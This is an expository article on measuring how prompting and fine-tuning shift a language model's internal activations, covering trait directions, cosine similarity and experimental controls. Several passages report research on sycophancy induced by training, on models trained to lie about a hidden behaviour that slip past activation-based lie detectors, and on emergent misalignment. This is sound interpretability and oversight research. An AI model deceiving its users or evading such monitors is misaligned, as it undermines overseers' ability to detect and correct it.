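# Comparing the effects of prompting and fine-tuning on a language model through directions in its activations

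## Two ways to change a model's behaviour, and what they do inside it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what comes before it. The two main ways to change its behaviour are prompting, which changes the text that goes in, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further and so changes the numbers that make up the network. Both alter the intermediate results that the model computes. Researchers can record those results to check whether a prompt and a training run that produce the same behaviour do so through the same internal change.

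### Tokens, layers and activations

A model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector of the same length and adds it on, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes, for layer ℓ, as

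h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again.

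Here, an activation is the vector in the residual stream at one token after one layer. Its length ranges from hundreds of numbers in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that several experiments use, has 32 layers and 2,560 numbers per activation, according to its developer, Qwen. A text of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations. Activations change with every input, unlike the model's weights, the roughly four billion numbers by which the layers multiply the vectors, which change only in training.

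### One trait, two routes

Flattery is a good trait to follow because both prompting and fine-tuning have already caused problems with it. Researchers call it sycophancy, a term that also covers agreeing with users who are wrong. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users to an unsettling degree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to training. Among other changes, the company had added a reward for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believes the changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

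OpenAI first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the effect. Restoring the previous version of the model then took about a day. The prompt may also have been part of the cause. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) found the line "you adapt to the user's tone and preference" in the older prompt and quoted an OpenAI employee who said that the original system message had had unintended effects. The weights and the prompt were thus both affecting the same trait, and we cannot tell from the flattering answers alone how much each contributed.

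Experiments can apply prompting and fine-tuning separately. To prompt the model, *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses pairs of system prompts, one of which opens by saying that the model is a "Sycophancy assistant" and the other that it is a helpful one. Examples can replace instructions. If the prompt contains five exchanges in which an assistant overpraises a weak poem or a hopeless business plan, the model will tend to do the same in the sixth. This is in-context learning (ICL), which leaves the weights unchanged. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note that ICL needs almost no data or computing but is highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt and the order of the examples.

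Fine-tuning can use the same gushing exchanges as training data. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the training program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the flattering response in each exchange, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. After enough of these steps, the model flatters without a special prompt.

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, it holds about 6.6 million numbers. At rank 8, B has 2,560 rows and 8 columns and A has 8 rows and 2,560 columns, so together they hold 40,960 numbers, about 0.6% as many. The result, a LoRA adapter, is easy to load and unload, which makes it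 convenient to compare a model with and without it. Training can also reduce sycophancy, and *MONICA* (2025) describes doing this in three small models by LoRA training on 2,000 pairs of better and worse responses.

### Why the internal comparison matters

Prompting and fine-tuning both change the activations in a model's residual stream. A prompt adds tokens before the question, and attention carries information from them to the question and the answer, without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weight matrices that process the tokens, while the input stays the same. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compares the two methods by subtracting the base model's activation from the adapted model's activation for the same input at the same layer. The model can be adapted with a LoRA adapter, full fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.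 The difference is an activation shift, which researchers usually average over many inputs.

If a prompt and an adapter both make the model flatter its user, do they shift its activations in the same way? They don't have to, because many different sets of 2,560 activation values can lead to the same next word.

People who build monitors have few real examples of models that learned in training to deceive, so they often develop lie detectors on models instructed to lie and hope that the detectors will also work on models trained to. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the AI Security Institute, tested whether such detectors do. The researchers trained models to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it. One model treated the user as a woman, said so in its written reasoning, and then answered that it had no information about the user's gender. The researchers tested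 three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, training each on prompted lies and fitting it separately to every model. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers let through, so guessing gives 0.5. The detectors' median scores were between 0.81 and 0.85 on a broad set of prompted lies, but only between 0.50 and 0.65 on the trained lies.

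Training does not explain all of that drop. When Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to produce the same lie about gender, two of the three detectors did badly again, probably because of the kind of lie. The third, a probe on the activation as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning is the more likely cause of its drop. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a related gap. Its detector scored 0.90 to 1.00 at separating instructed deception from truthful answers, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.53 to 0.72 when the deception arose without an instruction.

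If prompts and training do much the same thing inside a model, a researcher could also save compute by trying out a training run with a prompt. The wiki page *Activation-space analyses* describes a September 2026 project that did this for 134 character traits in Qwen3.5-4B. Measuring how prompts for all the traits shifted the model's activations took 47 minutes on one graphics processor. The project then measured how similar the traits were to each other, first using the prompted shifts and then using the weight changes in 134 LoRA adapters. The two sets of similarities had a correlation of 0.705, which makes the prompted shifts a useful but far from exact forecast of which trained traits will resemble each other.

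The forecast can also depend on the prompt's framing. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes produces broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and harmful examples in a prompt can have a similar effect. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the harmful answers fixed and varied only whether they appeared as demonstrations to continue, evidence, the assistant's own earlier turns or a tool's output. In a susceptible Gemini model, the demonstration framing raised broad misalignment by 30 to 32 percentage points. A researcher who had tried only a different framing would have expected much less misalignment from fine-tuning on the same text. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) instead examines forecasts of a model's alignment scores after fine-tuning, based on its activations on the test questions before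 fine-tuning.

Even when a prompted model and a fine-tuned model give the same outputs, their internal states may differ, and the models may then behave differently on untested inputs. *Comparing the learning dynamics of in-context learning and fine-tuning in language models* gives one reason to expect this. In medium-sized models, in-context learning kept a rich representation of the input, whereas supervised fine-tuning suppressed features irrelevant to the task. The paper only tentatively links this suppression to fine-tuning's weaker generalisation from few examples, but a model that has lost such features has less information to use when the task changes.

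### Traits as directions

Researchers can interpret a shift of 2,560 numbers using the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept or trait corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, so that moving an activation in that direction produces more of the trait. Ostermann and colleagues regard this as an approximation that need not hold for every concept or layer. Researchers find the direction for a trait by comparing activations from responses that show it with activations from responses that do not. They can then test the direction by steering, which means adding a vector in that direction to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the model shows more of the trait.

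In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for sycophancy and three other traits at 17 points in the training of the open model OLMo-3-7B. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished model. This is encouraging for comparing prompting with fine-tuning, because a direction from the original model is only useful for studying the fine-tuned one if it still represents the same trait after training.

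To see how comparing directions works, suppose an activation had only two entries, the first rising with flattery and the second with the length of the answer. A prompt shifts the activation by (4, 3), and a training run shifts it by (4, −3). Both add the same amount of flattery, but the prompt makes answers longer and the training makes them shorter.

The dot product of two vectors multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, which here gives 4 × 4 + 3 × (−3) = 7. Cosine similarity divides this by the lengths of both vectors. Each has length √(4² + 3²) = 5, so the cosine is 7 / (5 × 5) = 0.28. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction. The flattery direction, (1, 0), has a cosine of 4/5, or 0.8, with each shift. Both shifts agree well with the flattery direction but poorly with each other, because they differ in everything they do besides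 flattery. Cosine similarity ignores length, so if the training run had produced (8, 6), its cosine with the prompt's shift would have been 1 even though it was twice as long.

Measurements on real models so far give mixed evidence on whether prompting and fine-tuning shift activations in the same direction. For the 134 traits in Qwen3.5-4B, the prompted shift and the adapter's shift for the same trait were about equally long, and their typical cosine was 0.60. That is an angle of 53 degrees, and even a prompt and an adapter for different traits had a cosine of 0.34, so the project's summary page, *Activation space*, is generous in describing this as movement along largely the same direction. Gröger and colleagues, who prompted with examples where the wiki's project used written descriptions of a trait, found even less agreement. The part of the prompted change common to all inputs was nearly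 at right angles to the corresponding part for LoRA, although the resulting shifts came closer together in later layers.

### What a comparison consists of

Any such comparison starts with a baseline, the unmodified model answering a fixed set of questions with no special prompt. The wiki's project used the same 64 questions throughout. The researcher then measures how the activations shift from this baseline in two cases, first with the prompt and the original weights, then with the new weights and no prompt. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) reports that the effect of changing a prompt grows with depth, so both shifts must be measured at the same layer. The researcher compares each shift with a trait direction to see whether it is related to flattery, and compares the two shifts with each other, usually by cosine similarity, to see how closely they agree.

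The remaining ingredient is a set of controls, without which the other four can mislead. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), 24 versions of one model were each fine-tuned on a different trait. All 276 pairs of the resulting shifts had a positive cosine, even when the two traits were opposites in behaviour, largely because fine-tuning itself produced a shared drift. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, the largest changes in activation came from pairs that included an irrelevant prompt, so a large shift is not evidence of a trait. Researchers therefore compare shifts across different traits as well as within one, and subtract what all the shifts have in common. They also repeat the measurement on new questions to see how closely the results agree. In the wiki's project, shifts for the same trait and prompt, measured on two halves of the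 question set, had a cosine of 0.96, so even a perfect match between a prompt and an adapter would have come out slightly below 1.

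## Measuring the shifts and the trait direction

The prompt's shift, the training's shift and the trait direction are each the difference between two average activations, so their meaning depends on which activations the researcher averages.

### Definitions

Write h(x; θ) for the activation that a model with weights θ computes for the input x, at one chosen layer and averaged over the chosen tokens. Call the original weights θ₀ and the trained weights θ₁, and let c be a prompt that goes before the question x. Over a set of questions,

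prompt shift P = mean of [h(c + x; θ₀) − h(x; θ₀)]

fine-tuning shift F = mean of [h(x; θ₁) − h(x; θ₀)].

Both subtract the same baseline, h(x; θ₀), which is the original model's activation for the bare question. The trait direction has a different form:

v = mean of h over responses that show the trait − mean of h over responses that show its opposite.

If the trait is flattery, the first group might be gushing answers to people who ask for feedback on their poems, and the second might be candid answers to the same people.

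Averaging the shift vectors can make them cancel. If training shifts the activation for one question by (3, 0) and for another by (−3, 0), then F is zero, although both activations moved by 3. Some researchers therefore average the lengths of the shifts instead, which measures how far the activations moved but not in which direction.

### Building the trait direction

Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, describe the usual way to compute v, which they take from a 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues on persona vectors. For each trait, they write five system prompts that ask for it and five that ask for its opposite. The model answers 20 questions under both kinds of prompt. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, grades the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence, and the researchers keep those that score at least 50 on both. They run the kept answers through the model,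 average the activations over the response tokens, and subtract the mean for the opposite from the mean for the trait. They compute this difference at every layer and use the one from a layer near the middle.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, follow almost the same steps to find a direction for altruism, using 50 moral dilemmas as the questions. They keep a pair of answers only if the altruistic answer scores at least 50 and the other scores below 50.

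Because of the filter, v comes only from answers in which the instruction worked. A prompt shift usually averages over all answers, including those that didn't follow the prompt. The difference is small if nearly every answer passes, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues had pass rates as low as 14% for one way of eliciting evil.

They also tested how much the details of the method matter. Their models included base models, which have no training in following system prompts, so they described a character called Alex as cruel or kind and had the model continue a sentence about what Alex would do. They also tried dialogues in which Alex speaks next, and short stories. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with a different judge hardly changed the directions, with a cosine of at least 0.93 between old and new for each of four traits. Changing the format mattered far more. The evil directions from descriptions,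 dialogues and stories had pairwise cosines below 0.5, or angles of more than 60 degrees.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues nevertheless found that adding each of the three directions to OLMo-3's activations raised its average score for evil by 10 to 13 points out of 100, from about 2. But the directions brought out different facets of evil. The one from descriptions produced more wounded pride, while the one from dialogues produced more harm in the name of a cause and hardly any sadism. In a second model, Apertus-8B, the dialogue direction did produce sadism, so the format alone does not determine the facet. A comparison that uses only one of these directions could give a low score to a fine-tuned model that had become evil in another way.

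Directions extracted during pretraining also show that a direction can steer a model despite having a low cosine with the final direction. Those from the earliest usable checkpoint of OLMo-3 could already steer the finished chat model, although their cosine with the directions from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. The directions changed most in the early stages and then settled. The evil direction reached its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, whereas the humour direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Directions may form earlier than these results show, because the recipe only works once the model writes well enough to express the trait.

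### A direction made from prompts

The usual recipe builds v from prompted answers, which can tilt the comparison towards prompting. Suppose a researcher measures the prompt shift with the same instructions and questions that produced v, and every answer passes the judge. Let c⁺ ask for flattery and c⁻ for candour, and call their prompt shifts P⁺ and P⁻. The baseline then cancels:

v = mean of h(c⁺ + x; θ₀) − mean of h(c⁻ + x; θ₀) = P⁺ − P⁻.

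The prompt shift P⁺ is thus one of the two parts of v. If P⁺ and P⁻ have the same length and are at right angles, P⁺ has a cosine of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with v, whatever the two instructions are about. If they are still equal in length but have a cosine of 0.5 with each other, P⁺ has a cosine of 0.5 with v. The fine-tuning shift is not part of v. If the prompt shift is closer to the trait direction than the fine-tuning shift is, that could therefore be partly because v is computed from P⁺.

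Using separate instructions and questions for v and for P removes this overlap. v still depends on prompting, but high agreement is less automatic, because two prompts that change the same behaviour can have very different effects on the activations. For example, *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) found directions for three components of empathy, then gave the models personas, such as a cynical one. The cynical persona lowered the score for emotional reactions by as much as 0.74, but no persona changed the projection onto the matching direction by more than 0.055. Steering along that direction moved the score and the projection together in two models. About 97% of the squared length of the personas' shifts lay outside the space that the three directions span, so the cosine between such a shift and any direction in that space is at most about √0.03, or 0.17.

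Researchers can also build v without trait instructions. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits. Each pair has one sentence showing a high level of the trait and one showing a low level, matched in length, topic and structure. The direction is the average difference between the paired sentences' activations at the last token.

The trait direction v can also come from a fine-tuned model. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) used a model that training had made misaligned, and subtracted its activations on good medical advice from those on bad medical advice. A direction from a fine-tuned model may bias the comparison towards fine-tuning instead, but sometimes prompting cannot produce a direction at all. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) found that the open model gpt-oss-20b refused to answer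 when its system prompt contained the word "evil", so they had no positive examples. A direction from a fine-tuned version of the model still brought out the trait in the original. If a comparison gives the same result with v from prompting and v from fine-tuning, the source of v is unlikely to explain that result.

### The baseline and the chat format

A flattery prompt adds an instruction to flatter, but it also adds text. With the bare question as the baseline, P includes the effect of having any system prompt at all. A researcher can remove some of this effect by subtracting the activation under a neutral prompt n of the same length. The fine-tuned model must then receive the neutral prompt as well, or the two shifts no longer have the same starting point:

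P = mean of [h(c + x; θ₀) − h(n + x; θ₀)]

F = mean of [h(n + x; θ₁) − h(n + x; θ₀)].

The neutral prompt has effects of its own. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, irrelevant prompts changed activations the most, and switching between two specific prompts about the same attribute changed them the least. An off-topic filler could therefore add more to P than it removes. It is safer to try several neutral prompts and also report the result for the bare question.

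The model's default behaviour also affects what the baseline removes. Sun and Zhang compared prompts for altruism, prompts for self-interest and no prompt at all. The self-interest prompts and no prompt gave similar altruism ratings and similar projections onto the altruism direction. The model may already have been selfish by default, or selfishness may not be simply the reverse of altruism in its activations. In their steering tests, a strong push away from altruism made the model offer more money in two games, which gives some support to the second explanation.

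For other traits, the default lies at the opposite end. Zeng and colleagues call a trait natural if a model scores at least 70 out of 100 for it without any intervention and steering adds no more than 10 points. All nine of their traits for carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models they tested. A prompt that asks for a natural trait has little to change, so P may contain almost none of the trait even if v represents it well. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes the default in the direction by subtracting the average activation for many other characters from the activation for the model's usual assistant character.

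The chat format can change the baseline without the researcher noticing. Chat models expect special markers around the system prompt, the user's message and the answer, and each family of models has its own. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, had to put the system prompt inside the user's turn for Gemma, which has no system turn, and exclude a date that Llama's format inserts. According to *Activation-space analyses*, Qwen3.5's format turns on a reasoning section by default, and forgetting to turn it off had silently invalidated three earlier runs. If only one of the two conditions uses reasoning, the shift partly measures the effect of reasoning.

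### Tokens and layers

P is defined only at tokens that occur both with and without the system prompt, which are the user's question, the markers around it and the response. Wu and Henriksson calculate v in three ways, from all the prompt tokens, from the last prompt token and from the response tokens, and use the response-token version in their experiments. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the last prompt token. The activation there cannot depend on the wording of the answer, because the model has processed the instruction and the question but has not yet written anything. But this is only one position, and the model uses it to choose the first word, which may not show much flattery.

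A trained change may be easiest to detect at tokens other than the last prompt token. Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied models that had learned to hide a secret word while giving hints about it. They fed the difference between the trained and original activations to a system that describes activations in words, and checked whether the description named the secret word. The descriptions named it most often for tokens before the user's question, such as the markers around the system prompt. The markers that open the assistant's turn, which include the last prompt token, were the least informative.

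This test measures how readable the difference is, not where the shift is longest. It does show a mismatch between P and F on the markers that come before the system prompt. Attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the prompt cannot affect those markers. P is exactly zero there, however strong the prompt, while F can be large. The choice of token also affects the relative length of the shifts. *What the adapters do to activations* reports that the adapters' shifts matched the prompts' in length on response tokens but were typically only about a quarter as long on the user's question.

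The choice of layer matters just as much. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of LoRA training for mathematics. Ordinary SFT uses problems with solutions, while Theorem-SFT uses structured explanations of the theorems behind them. The researchers measured how much each method changed the weights, as a percentage of their original size. They also measured drift, the length of the shift as a percentage of the original activation's length, at the last prompt token. They used the same prompts for both methods and averaged the lengths, so opposite shifts could not cancel.

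| Layer (counting from 0) | Weight change, ordinary SFT | Weight change, Theorem-SFT | Drift, ordinary SFT | Drift, Theorem-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.460% | 0.501% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 0.469% | 0.566% | 77.9% | 20.8% |
| 20 | 0.542% | 0.647% | 127.4% | 34.5% |
| 25 | 0.543% | 0.666% | 142.1% | 46.6% |
| All 28 layers | 0.506% | 0.602% | 87.1% | 27.8% |

After the first layer, the two methods had moved the activations by almost the same amount. Ten layers later, ordinary SFT had moved them nearly four times as far as the other method, and by layer 20 its shift was longer than the original activation.

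The table also shows that the size of a weight update is a poor substitute for F. Theorem-SFT changed the weights more than ordinary SFT in every layer but moved the activations less. This can happen because a weight change affects an activation only through the vectors that the weights multiply, so a large change has no effect on inputs that lack the relevant component. Changes in different layers can also reinforce each other or cancel. Peng and colleagues measured one checkpoint on one set of prompts and did not establish why their two methods differed.

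Testing every layer and reporting the best one tends to overstate the agreement between prompting and training. The wiki's project avoided this by choosing layer 16 in advance and reporting the highest value across layers separately.

### Questions inside and outside the training topic

A fine-tuned model changes most on questions like those in its training data. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured this for 20 models with secret words, built from each of four original models. They wrote ten neutral prompts and took ten more from the word game the models had been trained to play. To measure a shift, they scaled the trained and original activations to the same length, squared the distance between them and divided the result by the typical spread among neutral prompts in the original model. A value of 1 means that training moved the activation about as far as activations usually differ between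 neutral prompts.

For the models built from Qwen2.5-7B, the median shift was 0.300 on prompts from the game and 0.088 on neutral ones. For those built from Llama-3.3-70B, the medians were 0.720 and 0.177. Across the four original models, the shifts were roughly 3 to 5 times as large on the game's prompts. Since the measure squares the distance, the activations moved about 1.6 to 2.3 times as far on those prompts as on neutral ones.

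The choice of test questions can therefore determine whether a training run looks stronger or weaker than a prompt. Suppose the training data contain only flattering reviews of poems, while the system prompt tells the model to flatter everyone. The training will probably look stronger on questions about poems, and the prompt on questions about tax. In the wiki's project, the 64 test questions came from the same pool as the adapters' training questions, so its fine-tuning shifts may be larger than they would be on unfamiliar questions.

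F is not zero even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with narrow training, for example on false facts about baking or risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They took the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer and averaged it separately for each of the first five tokens. The average shift was related to the training topic even though the text was not. For a model trained to love cats, it pointed to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers added the shift to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model brought up cats.

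The average over random text keeps only what training adds to almost every input. In these models, that was largely the topic. The researchers suspect overfitting, because removing this constant part made the models worse on their training data but better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though in some cases the model then learned less of what it was meant to learn.

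Narrow training data can distort the comparison between P and F. If every flattering example concerns a poem, F may point towards poetry as well as flattery. A prompt that asks for flattery in general should not shift P towards poetry, so the cosine between P and F will be lower even if they affect flattery identically. Training on more varied topics makes the comparison fairer.

### Separating the text from how the model processes it

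When a prompted model and an unprompted model each write their own response, two things differ. One model has a prompt in front of its response, and the responses contain different words. Let y₀ be the original model's answer without a prompt and y₁ its answer with the prompt c. For a single question, the shift on response tokens splits into two parts:

[h(c + x + y₁; θ₀) − h(x + y₁; θ₀)] + [h(x + y₁; θ₀) − h(x + y₀; θ₀)].

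The first bracket compares the same answer with and without the prompt, so it measures a change in processing. The second compares two answers in the unprompted model, so it measures the effect of different text. The fine-tuning shift splits the same way, with a change of weights in place of the prompt.

Two quite different interventions can look alike because they produce similar answers. For example, a prompt and a training run might lead to the same flattering answer, and the text of that answer alone might shift the activations by (3, 0). If the prompt's effect on processing adds (0, 1) and the training's adds (0, −1), the full shifts are (3, 1) and (3, −1). These have a cosine of 0.8, but the changes in processing have a cosine of −1. The high agreement comes entirely from the text, which would cause the same (3, 0) shift in the original model if someone else had written it.

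In the wiki's project, the correlation between prompted shifts and weight changes was 0.705 on response tokens but only 0.385 on the user's question, where the words were the same in every condition. The text of the answers seems to explain part of this gap, but probably not all of it, since the model also has less occasion to show a trait while it is processing a question.

Running the same response through the model under both conditions removes the difference in text. This is a form of teacher forcing, which means supplying the response tokens instead of letting the model choose them. Teacher-forced text can still differ between conditions. Sun and Zhang, for example, use teacher forcing on the different answers that the altruistic and selfish prompts produced.

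Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, kept the text identical. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote each response under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the response through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful, so the difference in activations could not come from the response's words. Nadaf did this in four unrelated domains, including code and sports, and found the four main directions of difference in each. The average overlap between domains was 0.513, where 1 means the same set of directions, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

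Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases, whereas random vectors of the same length had no such effect. The results come from only one model. The two system prompts also still differ in their wording, so some of the difference in activations may reflect the content of the prompts more than the character they describe.

The researcher must still choose which response to hold fixed. With a candid answer, a flattery prompt has little effect on the activations, because the answer contains no flattery. A flattering answer already produces many of the relevant activations without the prompt, so the prompt may add less. It is therefore best to score both answers with the original model, the original model given the prompt, and the fine-tuned model.

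## What cosine similarity and its alternatives measure

To compare a prompt shift P, a fine-tuning shift F and a trait direction v, researchers need to reduce these long vectors to a few numbers. Every way of doing this discards information, so two measures can give conflicting results for the same activations, and a similarity of 0.9 can indicate close agreement or almost nothing.

### The cosine between the two shifts

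The most direct measure is

cos(P, F) = (P · F) / (|P| |F|),

where |P| is the length of P. It stays the same if either shift becomes longer or shorter, or if both rotate together. It changes if the same vector is added to both, so an effect common to all prompts and training runs can raise it.

The square of the cosine, rather than the cosine itself, gives the share of one shift's squared length that lies along the other. The typical cosine of 0.60 between prompt and adapter shifts in Qwen3.5-4B therefore means that about 36% of the adapter shift's squared length lies along the prompt's shift and 64% is at right angles to it.

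Because the cosine ignores length, it is best to report the ratio |F|/|P| as well. A very short shift may hardly change any answers but can still be informative. *What the adapters do to activations* reports that the adapters' shifts on the user's question in Qwen3.5-4B could be as small as 5% of the prompts'. Even so, the pattern of similarities among the 134 traits there had a correlation of 0.92 with the pattern in the adapters' weights.

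### Using the trait direction as a yardstick

Researchers can compare a shift with v by the cosine, cos(P, v), or by the projection,

projection of P on v = (P · v) / |v|.

The projection of the shift onto v measures how far the activations moved towards flattery, and is unaffected by movement at right angles to v. The cosine indicates how much of the total movement was towards flattery, so it falls as movement at right angles to v grows. With v = (1, 0, 0), the shifts (3, 4, 0) and (3, 40, 0) both have a projection of 3, but their cosines with v are 0.6 and 0.07.

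Neither the projection on v nor the cosine with v shows whether two shifts point in the same direction. Suppose v points along the first coordinate, the second coordinate makes answers longer, and the third makes them more formal. A prompt shifts the activations by (3, 4, 0) and a training run shifts them by (3, 0, 4). Both shifts have length 5, a projection of 3 on v and a cosine of 0.6 with v, so both measures are the same for the two shifts. But the cosine between the shifts is 9/25, or 0.36, an angle of 69 degrees.

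We can work out how far apart two such shifts can be. Scale P, F and v to length 1, and split each shift into a part along v and a part at right angles to it:

P = c₁v + s₁e and F = c₂v + s₂f.

Here c₁ and c₂ are the cosines with v, e and f are vectors of length 1 at right angles to v, and each s is √(1 − c²). The cross terms vanish in the dot product, which leaves

cos(P, F) = c₁c₂ + s₁s₂(e · f).

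Since e · f can be anything from −1 to 1, the cosine between the shifts can range from c₁c₂ − s₁s₂ to c₁c₂ + s₁s₂. If both cosines with v are 0.6, then s₁ and s₂ are 0.8, and the range is 0.36 ± 0.64, or −0.28 to 1. Two shifts can therefore both look fairly flattering and still point in somewhat opposite directions. If both cosines with v are 0.9, the range narrows to between 0.62 and 1. When the two cosines with v are equal and positive, the cosine between the shifts is guaranteed to be positive only if each cosine with v exceeds 1/√2, or about 0.71.

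If the shifts P and F share only the trait, e · f is close to 0 and their cosine is close to c₁c₂. A much higher value means that they share something besides flattery, such as longer answers. A high cosine between P and F is therefore not evidence that either contains the trait. For example, two shifts of (0, 4, 0) have a cosine of 1 with each other but contain no flattery.

### How much of the prompt's shift the training reproduces

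Some questions are about amount as well as direction. For these, researchers can calculate the fraction recovered,

(F · P) / |P|² = (|F| / |P|) × cos(P, F).

This is the length of F's component along P, as a fraction of the length of P. In the 134-trait project described in *Activation-space analyses*, the median length ratio at layer 16 was 1.01 and the typical cosine was 0.60, so the adapters recovered roughly 0.61 of the prompts' shifts. A training run that moved the activations in exactly the same direction as the prompt, but only 61% as far, would get the same score, even though it would be a weaker version of the same change rather than a different change of about the same size. The fraction therefore needs to be reported with the length ratio and the cosine.

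The fraction is also asymmetric. If P is (1, 0) and F is (3, 4), the training recovers 3/1, or 300%, of the prompt's shift, although the cosine between P and F is 0.6. The prompt recovers 3/25, or 12%, of the training's shift. Multiplying the two fractions gives the square of the cosine, 0.36.

### Averages and single questions

P and F are averages over many questions, and averaging can greatly raise the cosine between two shifts. Suppose a prompt and a training run both shift the activations for every question by the same signal of length 1, plus a part of length 3 that is unrelated across questions and between the two interventions. For a single question, the dot product of the two shifts is about 1 and each squared length is about 1² + 3² = 10, so the cosine is about 0.1.

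Averaging over 64 questions keeps the common signal but shrinks the rest to 3/√64, or 0.375. The cosine of the averages is then about 1 / (1 + 0.375²), or 0.88. It would be 0.64 with 16 questions and 0.99 with 1,000.

Both results are correct. The prompt and the training have nearly the same average effect, but most of their effect on any one question differs. The 134-trait project always chose the most probable next token, so its activations contain no random variation from sampling. The part of the effect that varies between questions is therefore a real response to their content, not measurement error.

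We can also use this model to estimate the relative length of the question-specific part from a measured cosine. Shifts from the two halves of the project's question set, with 32 questions each, had a cosine of 0.96. If the model holds, the question-specific part was about 1.15 times as long as the common part, and the shifts for two single questions would have a cosine of about 0.43.

Gröger and colleagues compared the shift a LoRA adapter causes for a single input with that adapter's average shift. The mean cosine was 0.84 for a trained adapter and 0.66 for an untrained one with random weights, so a shift can be fairly consistent across inputs without the model having learned anything.

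### Why raw activations nearly always look alike

Some studies skip the subtraction and calculate the cosine between the activations themselves. This mostly measures what the two conditions had in common before either intervention.

Suppose the original activation h has length 10, and the prompt and the training add shifts P and F, each of length 1 and at right angles to h. The dot product of the two resulting activations is 100 + P · F, and each has a squared length of 101. Their cosine is therefore 1 if the shifts are identical, 100/101 (0.99) if they are unrelated, and 99/101 (0.98) if they are opposite, a range of about 0.02.

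This matters for a result in *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025). They trained ten versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one high and one low for each of the five main personality traits, using 10,000 dialogues per version. The training worked. For extraversion, on a scale from 1 to 5, the original model scored 2.80, the high version 4.48 and the low version 1.95. They then gave the original model a personality prompt, ran it and the trained models on the same questionnaire, and compared their activations layer by layer. The cosine similarities stayed above 0.90, which Sun and colleagues took as evidence of strong alignment between prompted and trained traits.

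A raw cosine above 0.90 cannot support that conclusion by itself. If the two shifts are equally long and at right angles to h, the cosine is at least 0.90 for unrelated shifts up to a third of the length of h, and even for opposite shifts up to 23% of its length.

The paper's other comparison is more useful. Without the personality prompt, the cosine between the original and trained models fell steadily with depth. If the prompt raises the cosine at the same layers, it has moved the original model's activations closer to the trained model's. For shifts that are short compared with h and at right angles to it, this happens when |F − P| is less than |F|, which simplifies to

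(F · P) / |P|² > 1/2.

The fraction recovered has to be more than half. Raw cosines can therefore provide evidence if researchers compare the prompted value with the unprompted one and also test a mismatched pair. If a prompt for low extraversion brings the activations as close to those of the high-extraversion model as a prompt for high extraversion does, the similarity has little to do with extraversion.

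### Comparing how inputs are arranged

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) takes the pattern of similarities between different inputs' activations in one condition and compares it with the pattern for the same inputs in the other. It does not compare directions of change.

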